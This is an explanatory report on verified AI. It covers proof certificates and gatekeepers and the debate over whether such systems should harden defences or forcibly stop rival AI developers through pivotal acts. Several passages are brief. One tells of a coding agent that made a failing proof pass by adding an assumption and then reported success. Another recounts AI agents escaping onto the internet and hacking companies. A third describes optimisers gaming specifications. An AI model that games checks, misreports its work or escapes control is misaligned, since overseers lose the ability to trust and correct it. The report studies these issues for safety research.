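# Hardening defences or stopping rivals: what verified AI would be deployed to do

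## What is verified AI, and what are the two things it might be used for?

Verified AI, or guaranteed-safe AI, is an AI system that comes with a checkable mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within set limits. The proof holds relative to a mathematical description of the world, so somebody has to judge how well that description matches the real world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the approach and set out its usual framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, has run a programme since 2024 to build the tools for it.

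Much of the interest in verified AI is commercial, since a proof might persuade a grid operator or a maker of medical devices to use AI where it otherwise would not. Some of the people involved have the larger aim of getting the world through the years in which AI becomes dangerous. Verified AI could serve that aim in two different ways, by making software, infrastructure and biological defences hard to attack, or by stopping other people from building dangerous AI.

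### Three parts and a small power grid

Developers today mostly test their systems. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including those that no tester thought to try.

The framework has three parts. A world model describes the system's environment mathematically, so that one can ask what might follow from a given action. A safety specification states formally which outcomes are unacceptable and how improbable they must be. A verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, one can still prove things about a system's outputs, but not about their effects on people.

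Engineers increasingly use neural networks as controllers in power systems, where testing alone cannot give the guarantees required, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes. Suppose, for example, that an AI controller has to hold a power grid's frequency near 50 hertz, and let *d* be how far the frequency is from that target. The figures here are invented, and the model is much simpler than a real grid. In the world model, the controller halves *d* at every step, and then customers, weather and failing power stations push the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz, except for a bigger push that comes once in ten thousand years on average. The specification is that the chance of a blackout in any year must not exceed one in ten thousand, where "blackout" means that *d* reaches 0.5 hertz and protective equipment starts cutting customers off.

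The proof assumes that *d* starts at 0.1 at most. Whenever *d* is at most 0.2, halving it gives at most 0.1, and an ordinary push then brings it to at most 0.2. So *d* can't reach 0.5 without the rare big push, which in the model has a one in ten thousand chance each year.

Control engineers call the function at the centre of this argument a barrier certificate. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) defines it as a function *B* on the states of a system, together with three numbers γ ≤ δ < η. *B* is at most γ in every starting state and at least η in every unsafe one, and if *B* is at most δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step, whatever the disturbance. In the toy grid, *B* is *d*, and γ, δ and η are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Real systems have many more variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 of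 them, but their method relies on monotonicity, which means that raising a state or an input never lowers what comes later. Plenty of systems lack this property.

### Why nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof

Checking that 0.2 works is easy. Finding a suitable *B* for a system with thousands of variables is very hard, and researchers want AI to do it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the ARIA programme's thesis, Ammann describes certificates that are themselves neural networks and take far less effort to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the task to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the needle is easy to recognise. They put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to understand that code, but not the proof or the AI that produced it.

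A proof certificate, then, is a record that lets a small, trusted program check a proof without trusting whoever found it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Take two switches, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

1. *x* is on or *y* is on.
2. *x* is on or *y* is off.
3. *x* is off or *y* is on.
4. *x* is off or *y* is off.

No setting of the switches meets all four conditions, and the certificate for that claim has two steps. Step 5 adds the condition "*x* is on" and cites conditions 1 and 2, because if *x* were off, condition 1 would force *y* on and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 cites 5, 3 and 4 to reach a contradiction, because *x* is on, so condition 3 forces *y* on and condition 4 fails. The checker follows the citations in order and never searches, which keeps it small enough for people or machines to prove it correct.

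Certificates matter to security engineers because they often need to know whether an attack on a system exists. A program that finds an attack can display it, but a program that reports no attack exists needs a certificate as evidence. Philipp had AI agents write all the code and proofs, and treated the agents as untrusted throughout. This was reasonable, since a coding agent in an earlier industrial project had made a failing proof pass by adding an assumption, and then reported success. The work also turned up errors in five solvers and three proof checkers, so conventional tools deserve some suspicion too. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a project on verified hardware, no human reads any proof. Reviewers consider only whether the proof passed the checker and whether the statement proved is the one people meant.

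*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the ARIA thesis, proposes a safeguard based on this asymmetry, called a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper lets an AI system act only when a checked proof shows that the system's behaviour meets the specification. If the check fails, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

### How the guarantee fails

The toy grid can black out even if the proof is correct, because the proof applies only to the modelled grid, where the controller removes half the deviation at each step. Suppose the real generators respond slowly, so that the controller removes only a tenth. Six ordinary pushes in the same direction then carry *d* from 0.1 past 0.5.

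Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the grid's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any hour, the chance that it is wrong at least once in the 8,760 hours of a year is almost 0.9 per cent. That is nearly ninety times the blackout risk that the proof allowed, so most of the danger now comes from errors in the model. The problem is harder when people are part of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover all of them, which makes the proof harder to get.

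Specifications fail differently. The one above defines a blackout by frequency, so a controller could satisfy it by disconnecting a town to keep the frequency stable. Frequency is a proxy for what the operator wants, and a strong optimiser tends to find ways to satisfy a proxy without achieving the real aim. A better specification would bound the harm itself. Dalrymple proposes a limit on the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. That needs a formal account of harm, which is easier to write for a grid than for a chatbot. Careful procedure does not remove the problem either. Philipp freezes each specification after review so that the AI agents cannot quietly weaken it, but concedes that "a wrong specification can be frozen."

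### The vocabulary of the dangerous years

The acute risk period is the years in which someone could build an AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) used the phrase in a fundraising post that proposed ending this period first, then using the stable period that follows to work out without hurry what a good long-run future would be. *Acute Risk Period*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, defines the term more broadly to include nuclear war.

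A pivotal act is a single action, usually by one actor using powerful AI, that ends the period of acute risk, typically by stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. LessWrong's definition reserves the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard". Raising the odds of a good outcome from 10 to 90 per cent would count, but raising them from 50 to 51 would not. Critics object that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous.

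A pivotal process is a series of steps by many actors that together have the same result as a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines an "AI immune system" that includes electromagnetic-pulse emitters in many jurisdictions. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

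Proof alone does not settle which of these, if any, verified AI belongs to, because that depends on how someone uses the system. The LessWrong definition gives the example of an AI that can output only machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. Such an AI would not be pivotal, however much it did for mathematics, because other people would go on building AI as before.

### Whose property, and who consented

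Defensive hardening means making systems that one owns, or has been asked to protect, difficult to attack or quick to recover. Whether it can work at an affordable cost depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. Coercive prevention means stopping others, without their consent, from developing or using AI. The same verified AI could in principle do either, and the two uses differ in whose property it acts on and who agreed.

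Two kinds of action fall between hardening defences and stopping rivals. An actor can decline to sell or publish its own technology, which leaves other people's property alone but may well be aimed at them. Or several actors can agree to limits on their own AI development through a treaty, a law or a contract.

| Case | Whose property | Who consented | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a water utility's software | The utility's | The utility, which asked | Defensive hardening |
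| Screening DNA orders | The synthesis company's | The company, not the customer it refuses | Defensive hardening, with some withholding |
| Export controls on chips | The chipmaker's, until the sale | The exporting state, perhaps not the chipmaker, not the buyer | Withholding, under compulsion |
| A treaty cap on training | Each party's own data centres | The governments that signed | Agreed restraint |
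| Disabling a rival's data centre | The rival's | Only the attacker | Coercive prevention |
| A national law that halts a training run | The developer's | The legislature, perhaps not the developer | Disputed |

The water utility and the data centre are easy cases. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple proposes a formally verified firewall for the internet links that water systems and power grids now rely on, and a utility that installs one has not interfered with anyone else. It still matters that the utility asked for it. An outsider who broke into the utility's network to fix a security hole that its managers had ignored would make the water supply safer, but would also be acting on someone else's property without consent.

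DNA screening looks harmless when the company that makes the DNA runs the check on its own machines, because a customer whose order it refuses loses nothing they owned. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a laboratory might own one of these. A laboratory that knew about the lock when it bought the machine accepted it as part of the contract, but if a government orders every manufacturer to fit one, neither maker nor buyer has much say. The same list of easy early tasks includes AI chips with a remote kill-switch. A company that fits the switch to chips in its own data centre hardens them against theft. If it sells such chips to a competitor, whoever holds the switch can shut down the competitor's work.

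Export controls are further from hardening than a chipmaker's refusal to sell its own goods, because a state forbids a willing seller to deal with a willing buyer. The state often does this to slow the buyer down, a motive that resembles that of sabotage. But the state doesn't interfere with anything the buyer owns, and the buyer remains free to design its own chips, which seems reason enough to treat export controls separately from coercive prevention.

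Under a treaty cap, each government accepts limits on data centres in its own territory. Proof certificates could help because, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, they would let parties who barely trust one another confirm that each is complying, as inspection has done for nuclear treaties. But a holdout, an actor who does not join the agreement and keeps building, has not consented to these limits. If the signatories disable a holdout's data centre, their agreement with each other does not make the act less coercive.

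The national law is the hardest to classify. The state can send the police to enforce it on the developer's own machines, even if the developer objects. If only the developer's own consent counts, this is coercive prevention. Yet the developer chose to work under that legal order and can challenge the law in court, and few people regard closing an unsafe factory as a seizure of power. The classification therefore depends on whether consent to a legislature's authority counts as consent to the particular laws it makes. Someone who thinks it does can call the law agreed restraint, but only inside the country's borders, because a developer abroad never accepted that legislature's authority.

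## Why do people object to a pivotal act?

People who object to pivotal acts are mostly answering one argument for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known version of it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. *AGI Ruin* lists many reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly every kind of thinking, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who expects everyone to die by default will tolerate remedies that look monstrous to anyone more hopeful, and this difference in outlook affects the whole dispute.

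### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument starts from the spread of hardware and knowledge. Developers train AI on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are in data centres, offices and homes all over the world, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, followed by ever weaker actors. An agreement among the strongest developers to hold back would only postpone this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

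The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of developers who might cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six developers has a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. If the leading developer makes its own AI perfectly safe and does nothing else, the chance falls only to 41 per cent. If the number of careless developers later grows to twenty, it rises to 88 per cent.

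Yudkowsky argued that a safe but weak AI does not help much, because somebody else will build a strong one. His usual example was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accused of disdaining all talk of AGI safety. He imagined Facebook destroying the world six months after a careful lab had finished its harmless system. He concluded that while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to prevent the others from building a version that kills everyone.

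Mutual restraint looks fragile in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, backed a pause in AI development only if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Fortune's reporter thought this unlikely, since most of the probable parties were racing one another and three of the main labs were close to going public.

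Yudkowsky's most disputed claim is that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning that no AI weak enough to be harmless whatever its aims could stop every other dangerous AGI from appearing. He reasons that if a weak AI could do this, people could do it already, and they can't because they face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want them to succeed. They would therefore need an AI that finds solutions they were nowhere near finding, and such an AI is dangerous if its aims are wrong. Its builders would be relying on its design to stop it from killing everybody. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable. The builders also couldn't practise, because other people would notice the failed attempts.

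This reasoning leaves out the things people are smart enough to do but don't do because they can't agree. A weak AI, or just some frightening evidence, might change what they agree to. Yudkowsky dismissed one version of this idea, in which GPT-4 improves public debate by explaining science on Twitter, because it would not stop anyone from building AGI. He said less about evidence that persuades governments, and his critics start from there.

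### What "burn all GPUs" is meant to show

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which nanomachines, or molecular-scale robots, find and destroy every GPU in the world. He says he does not advocate this. The machines would have to search an extremely complicated open environment, which would make the AI controlling them needlessly hard to align. He calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act would take. The acts he considers realistic all lie outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make publicly without scandal, so he chose one he could honestly disown.

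Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, asking whether each one could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many clever proposals fail, because either the system is too weak for the job or the proposal no longer makes it safe.

Burning the chips would not be enough, because factories could make more and governments that had lost their data centres would regard the team responsible as an enemy. The team would have to keep the factories shut and withstand several armies, probably for years. A team able to do that would be close to a world government, which is a large part of why people object to the example.

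Some acts that fit the term involve no destruction. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that copies fifty researchers' minds into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would then have about 27 years to work on alignment in a single day, and no one else's hardware would be damaged. The entry also counts a large enough increase in human intelligence as a pivotal act. But few people in the argument had these cases in mind. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that most people had picked the term up from context without reading the definition.

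### How an intention does harm before anyone acts

Critch had criticised such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), two months before Yudkowsky's list appeared. He objected to the idea that a team with safe AGI should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, which is narrower than the Arbital definition of a pivotal act. He counts a method as force, whether or not it hurts anyone, if it violates or threatens to violate private property or the norms of public communication. His examples are hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, generating media campaigns to get them shut down legally, and threatening to do any of these.

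Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction. He also agrees that if other projects are allowed to run after the first group builds it safely, one of them will probably go wrong, though he would make the world, rather than the group, responsible for allowing them. But he denies that the group should therefore build weapons against its rivals. He argues that a company will probably develop surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company does not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

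Most of the post is about what happens to a team that plans to use force anyway. It has to hire people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions become reluctant to work with it. As the team grows, staff who don't know one another well start to wonder who might betray the plan. If it acquires a powerful technology, the team will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves.

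Planning a pivotal act also changes how rivals behave. The team might try to keep its intention secret, but people change jobs and take what they know with them. Once other companies learn that a competitor is willing to attack their hardware, they fear for their own physical safety, because a raid on a data centre could accidentally kill someone. They also conclude that whoever comes second will lose everything. Both beliefs push them to move faster and take more risks, so the plan can make a catastrophe more likely even if the team never builds the AI.

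This argument is about incentives, and Critch gives no evidence for it from the history of any lab. He had met at least a dozen people who sincerely favoured forcible pivotal acts, but knew of no successful company that did. Still, the mechanism is an ordinary arms race, and it doesn't depend on details of the technology.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. But he argues that AGI developers should not plan or build these capabilities. One commenter answered that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter added that people who expect to persuade the United Nations rarely favour acting alone, so the real disagreement is about how far institutions can be persuaded.

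Sceptics of persuasion often cite gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. The world has not banned these experiments, even though governments have seen what a pandemic does and no giant industry depends on them. The warning is fair, but a demonstration that AI could overthrow a government might alarm officials in a way that a virus does not.

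### From one act to many

In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes Yudkowsky's passage on weak acts with approval but draws the opposite conclusion, that no single actor should try to change the world's course if doing so alone requires frightening power. The "AI immune system" described earlier, with its secure internet and pulse emitters in many countries, was his example of a change that many institutions could each make in part.

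He prefers a process for two reasons. It can proceed in pieces, so nobody has to change the whole world at once and get it right. It is also easier in some ways, because the participants don't keep alarming everyone else and no lab has to staff itself with people who think like villains. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict success. He asks readers to assume that the immune system would work, since he cares here about how the outcome comes about.

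Yudkowsky did not accept this. In a reply under the post, he asked whether "way more secure" meant that AIs with superhuman skill had rewritten every system so that nobody could hack it, even by Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. A proof about the software alone would not rule out such an attack, just as the toy grid's proof did not account for the slow generators. Yudkowsky also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote, and he said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" because he wanted to be frank.

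Other commenters added details that mostly favour Yudkowsky. One who works on hardware and software systems thought the fear of exotic attacks was exaggerated, since Rowhammer works only if the attacker knows the exact machine and can run code on it. A simple device with fixed code and several computers voting on each step is already close to unhackable. But a device that looks for rogue AI can't be that simple, because it has to read whatever traffic arrives. Another commenter argued that an imprecise detector would either shut down nearly everything or miss the rogue AI. A precise one would have to be right from the start or else receive constant updates, which would let an attacker target the people who write them.

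The engineer also suspected that a pulse emitter without a nuclear device would be a missile with a chemical warhead. If the system were in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, would it fire? Having several states build the parts doesn't answer that question. It divides the work and perhaps the authority, but the system would still use force, possibly against people who never consented.

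Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He worried that adding steps and actors to a plan would obscure which part is supposed to prevent disaster, making flaws harder to spot. He also argued that by renouncing drastic action, a lab may become less likely to cause a disaster without making one less likely overall. He compared this to American regulators blocking Covid tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but led to much more harm from the lack of testing.

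Bensinger estimated that, if the world gets saved, there is about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a pivotal process is what saves it. Another commenter gave the same range for deliberately planned pivotal acts. Neither had much more than general intuitions to go on.

### If nobody else is acting

Defenders of pivotal acts usually agree that a competent worldwide effort would be better than a single team. But they argue that no such effort exists, so the task falls to whoever has the technology when the danger comes. In their view, refusing to act would not leave the decision to humanity, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to decide.

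Supporters of a pivotal act also accept that a small group should not settle humanity's future. They think the group should end the danger and then leave every larger question to a process that lets people change their minds. MIRI proposed this order in 2017, with stability first and reflection afterwards. Such an act would be a far more limited use of power than a conquest.

The reply works well against someone who would rather do nothing but less well against Critch, because a team that prepares to act alone may be one reason no joint effort forms. The promise to hand over power also has a weakness, because the people who made it would judge when the danger had passed, and nobody outside would be strong enough to overrule them.

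### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejected the pivotal act framework itself. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that no particular act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI, he wrote, can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI could do, and by using up the "free energy" on which an unaligned AI might otherwise grow explosively. "Free energy" here presumably means things like badly protected computers and business opportunities that nobody has yet taken.

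Several small reductions in risk can add up to a large one. If ten separate measures each removed a fifth of the remaining risk, about 11 per cent of the original risk would be left, though none of the ten would meet the definition of a pivotal act. One critic of the term complained under Critch's second post that it rules out thinking about such steps, for example a programme with a good chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. But even a smaller risk accumulates for as long as it lasts, so Christiano's approach eventually needs alignment research to remove what remains. He thought AI would greatly accelerate that research before becoming catastrophically dangerous, but Yudkowsky doubted it.

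Christiano also argued that existing states would correctly see a pivotal act as a threat to their existence. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a lab gains overwhelming hard power and uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers, but the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order. Christiano thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly and how strongly governments would respond. He conceded that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy, and that Covid had lowered his confidence in humanity's ability to rise to a challenge. But he still rated humanity's chances of managing it well above Yudkowsky's overall estimate of its chance of survival, which makes it odd for a pessimist to prefer a pivotal act by a lab.

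Yudkowsky argued that people could not check a pivotal plan proposed by an AI, a claim that bears directly on verified AI. Christiano answered that in almost every field of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding it. Proof certificates are the clearest example, although a checked proof supports a plan only within the world model the proof assumes.

Both men have since put more weight on governments. MIRI's researchers, including Yudkowsky, now state that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). This fits the exception Yudkowsky allowed in 2022, a halt to progress everywhere. Christiano has become more worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he said in November that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause until alignment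 and security are much better. Neither position requires a lab to overpower its rivals, but someone would still have to enforce a worldwide halt.

### Five objections in one

Critch divides his case into the harm done by intending to carry out a pivotal act, the flaws in the argument for one, and the question of who should act. This report divides the objections into five, drawing also on the rest of the exchange. The objections are usually raised together, but they are separated here because a plan can avoid one and still face the others.

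1. One actor decides for everyone. A lab or a state acts on its own judgement of how dangerous AI is, and billions of people live with the result. This applies even to the lab that runs fifty researchers at high speed, which takes nothing from anyone. The best answer is that waiting also decides for everyone when nobody else is acting.

2. It interferes by force. The act destroys or disables what belongs to others, or threatens to. Several governments acting together could do this as easily as one company, so sharing the decision does not remove the complaint. Yudkowsky's questions about countries that refuse monitoring are about force in this sense.

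3. It needs dangerous capability. An AI able to stop every rival could also do enormous damage if its design were wrong. Containing less capable systems is already hard: in July 2026, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount, AI agents that had escaped onto the internet from OpenAI hacked other companies. Verified AI addresses this complaint most directly, since a gatekeeper would let a strong system act only within proved limits. The proof would need a world model broad enough for the task, however, and hunting down every GPU on Earth involves almost everything.

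4. The intention alone provokes rivals. This is Critch's complaint, and it applies from the day a team forms. It depends on what rivals believe, so a team with purely protective plans could set off the same race if outsiders could not tell its plans from hostile ones.

5. It leaves power concentrated. Even after a wise and successful act, whoever carried it out still has the means to do it again for worse reasons. Force is not essential here either. Arbital lists a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal event, and states could in principle set one up by treaty.

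A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked why a leading project with safe AI would have to stop anyone. The commenter suggested that it could make people harder to harm, for instance by deploying vaccines against new viruses, and help rivals strike bargains. It could also shut down an AI that attacked people, which would break fewer norms than shutting it down in advance. The commenter later accepted that attackers often have the advantage by default, and that a careful project might fall behind less cautious ones because it spent time and money on safety.

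## How have proponents described the purpose of verified AI since 2022?

Proponents of verified AI began with an aim close to a pivotal act and have since moved to a more modest one. In December 2022 David Dalrymple wanted a verified system that would help end the acute risk period for the whole world. By May 2026 the ARIA programme he had started aimed mainly to make software and infrastructure harder to attack. In most documents written between those dates, proponents mix defence with prevention and seldom say which they mean.

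### The question Dalrymple asked

In *AI Neorealism* (2022), Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, asked how best to build an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than those the world already faces. He thought that giving an AI human values and making one do whatever its operators want might be useful subproblems, but that they probably didn't need to be solved first.

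The post lists the dangers Dalrymple had in mind. A person or group might use AI to destroy the world or take it over, or an AI might do so for its own ends. AI systems might gradually buy nearly all the means of production through trades that each look innocent, or become persuasive enough to make people adopt any goal. New weapons might favour attackers so strongly that armies would feel they had to strike first. Having a harmless AI of one's own removes none of these dangers, so the system in his question had to do something about other people's AI. The word "ethically" limits how it could do that but doesn't specify a method.

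Dalrymple hoped to rely heavily on negotiation. He was optimistic that states and companies would adopt a safer strategy, even one less competitive than ordinary AI, if it was plainly much better for every member of a coalition large enough to carry it out. Such a coalition need not include everybody, and he did not say how it should treat outsiders.

### The Open Agency Architecture

He answered the same month in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI that changes society on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. "Open agency" is the engineer Eric Drexler's term for an arrangement of people and many AI services that works more like an organisation than a single agent.

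The work begins with AI services that turn scientific data into formal descriptions of the world, which people check much as programmers review one another's code. Other services help stakeholders express their wishes in the same formal language, and invent situations that people would hate even though they satisfy the wishes as written. A training program then looks for policies (rules for choosing actions) that do well in this formal model, while a verified simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong. A "bargaining solver" calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy, and picks one for which no alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The stakeholders then compare that policy with where the world is heading without it, and decide, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to deploy it.

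The world model in this plan consists of a range of models. In the toy grid, engineers who did not know how fast the generators respond would require the proof to hold whether the controller removes half of the deviation at each step or only a tenth. The proof fails at a tenth, so they would learn of the problem before connecting anything to a real grid.

Dalrymple assumed that people can build a world model that they fully understand and that covers enough science to end the acute risk period, and that they can find formal conditions that make human survival very likely if all of them hold. He also assumed that checking a trained AI against those conditions will become feasible soon enough, and that training can produce capable systems that work only for a fixed time. He called all four assumptions plausible, and expected any false one to come to light before deployment, so that the attempt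 would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

One commenter restated the idea using the example of proving that a policy will put two strawberries, identical cell for cell, on a plate and have no other large effect on the world. The commenter thought that finding such a policy would mean building and aligning an AGI. Dalrymple told another reader that the science in the world model would mostly be known already, but that the engineering would need ingenuity much faster than a human's. The plan thus calls for the kind of capability critics of pivotal acts fear, and relies on the proof to contain it.

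In a footnote, Dalrymple wrote that the deployed system would spend an initial period "building planetary-scale infrastructure". During that period the specification would cover only the effects of the system's own actions, but afterwards it would cover the state of the world, whoever was responsible. A catastrophe caused by somebody else's AI would then count as a failure of the system, so the system would have to protect people from such AI or stop anyone from building it. Dalrymple did not say which it would do, or what the infrastructure would be.

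He called the system a stop-gap and said that the arrangement should end. The founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to "some number of decades", weighing the harm of fixing some things in place for that long against the time researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment.

In a Q&A under the post, Dalrymple said he would prefer AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents. But he feared that somebody would build AGI before such plans succeeded, unless there was also a plan to build "an anti-AGI defensive TAI" that required less insight into human values. The phrase could describe a system that shields people from AGI, or one that keeps anybody from building it.

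### Nanobots or a persuasive chatbot

In April 2023, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, described the aim more explicitly. Dalrymple proofread their explanation, so he presumably accepted that description.

Kolly and Segerie propose that stakeholders choose a pivotal process for the system to carry out and write it into the specification alongside the safety conditions. They give two examples in a parenthesis, "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot", and don't say what either would do. Nanobots could watch for new viruses and a chatbot could persuade people with the truth, but the examples also resemble the tiny robots and media campaigns that Critch had counted as force a year earlier. Kolly and Segerie also stretch Critch's term "pivotal process", since many parties make the decision but only one system acts on it. This partly answers the complaint that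 one actor decides for everyone, but it still leaves great power in one system.

Most of the safety conditions would forbid the system to cross boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Dalrymple thought that preventing a catastrophe did not require a full account of what people value. He compared this to protecting someone's hearing, since a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that sound below 80 decibels is safe. Under such conditions the system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which arises inside the body. The same principle seems to rule out sending nanobots into a competitor's data centre, if companies have boundaries too. But Kolly and Segerie expected that the conditions would conflict most of the time and that stakeholders would bargain over them and so might give up a competitor's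 boundary.

The time limits are much shorter than in the first post. The top-level policy might run for a week, and the narrow systems under it for a minute each. In training, the reward turns negative if a system runs past its limit. This gives it a shutdown timer, though not a shutdown button. People could start again if they disliked the result. But keeping the world safe for ten years would take about 520 consecutive one-week runs, and it might be hard to let the system lapse once everyone depended on it. Kolly and Segerie themselves thought it could be risky to rely for decades on a partial specification when the system had so much influence.

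The plan also required the major labs to agree, before the system existed, to stop developing larger models for at least a year. This was because building the world model would require AI close to AGI, and Kolly and Segerie thought AI this capable could already start improving itself. A single lab that refused to stop could ruin the plan.

Dalrymple thought that companies and states would find it easier to join a coalition if they knew how it would govern the result and believed that even the winner of a race might face catastrophe. He wanted the labs to commit by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium to be at work by 2029. He also wrote of "imposing" the architecture through regulation or control of computing power, for fairness as well as safety, as long as somebody settled who the powerful stakeholders would be. He suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives.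 These proposals leave room for stopping rivals by law, and perhaps by other means against anyone the law does not reach.

One of the pair reviewed the plan about two years later and still thought it was the only one that could produce an AI capable of "a true pivotal act". The reviewer liked that the plan might do so somewhat democratically, but thought it would probably not happen in time. Nobody had built even the toy version in a video game that the 2023 roadmap called for. Another reviewer doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe with this approach, and thought a useful system would need to do at least that. This reviewer also understood the plan as a stable end state, because it offered no safe way to automate safety research. If that is right, the stop-gap might last much longer than Dalrymple intended.

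### Chips that run only certified programs

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, openly included prevention among the purposes of verified AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they proposed that powerful hardware should run a program only after checking a proof that it meets a specification. The chip would make running any other program physically impossible, so nobody would need to threaten offenders with legal action.

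Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it by drone and publicise the attack with social media bots. They would put a check at every stage. The design software would not output a molecule without a proof that it was safe for people, and the data centre would not run AI without a certificate. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would need proofs before they operated, and the bots would need proof that they were human. Some of these checks protect the owner's equipment from intruders, while others restrict what the owner can do with it.

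Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains. They write that control of these can be used to "limit the rate of advancement of frontier AGI". Yudkowsky's example was to burn the GPUs, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would leave them in place and restrict what they can run.

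Like Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Omohundro think careful labs are not enough, because others can copy a model and run it on whatever hardware they can get. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked it within a week. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that ordinary politics or company policy could stop this.

They also argue from logic that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a hostile AGI may find it. But this argument concerns only whether a proof exists, and the shortest proof that a system is safe may be too long for anyone to find. Any proof is also only as reliable as its world model.

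Tegmark and Omohundro liken the policy to drug approval, with society agreeing on the standards and machines enforcing them. Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check. They suggest several further controls:

- an expiry date, after which a program no longer runs;
- a satellite-positioning module that lets a chip work only in permitted places;
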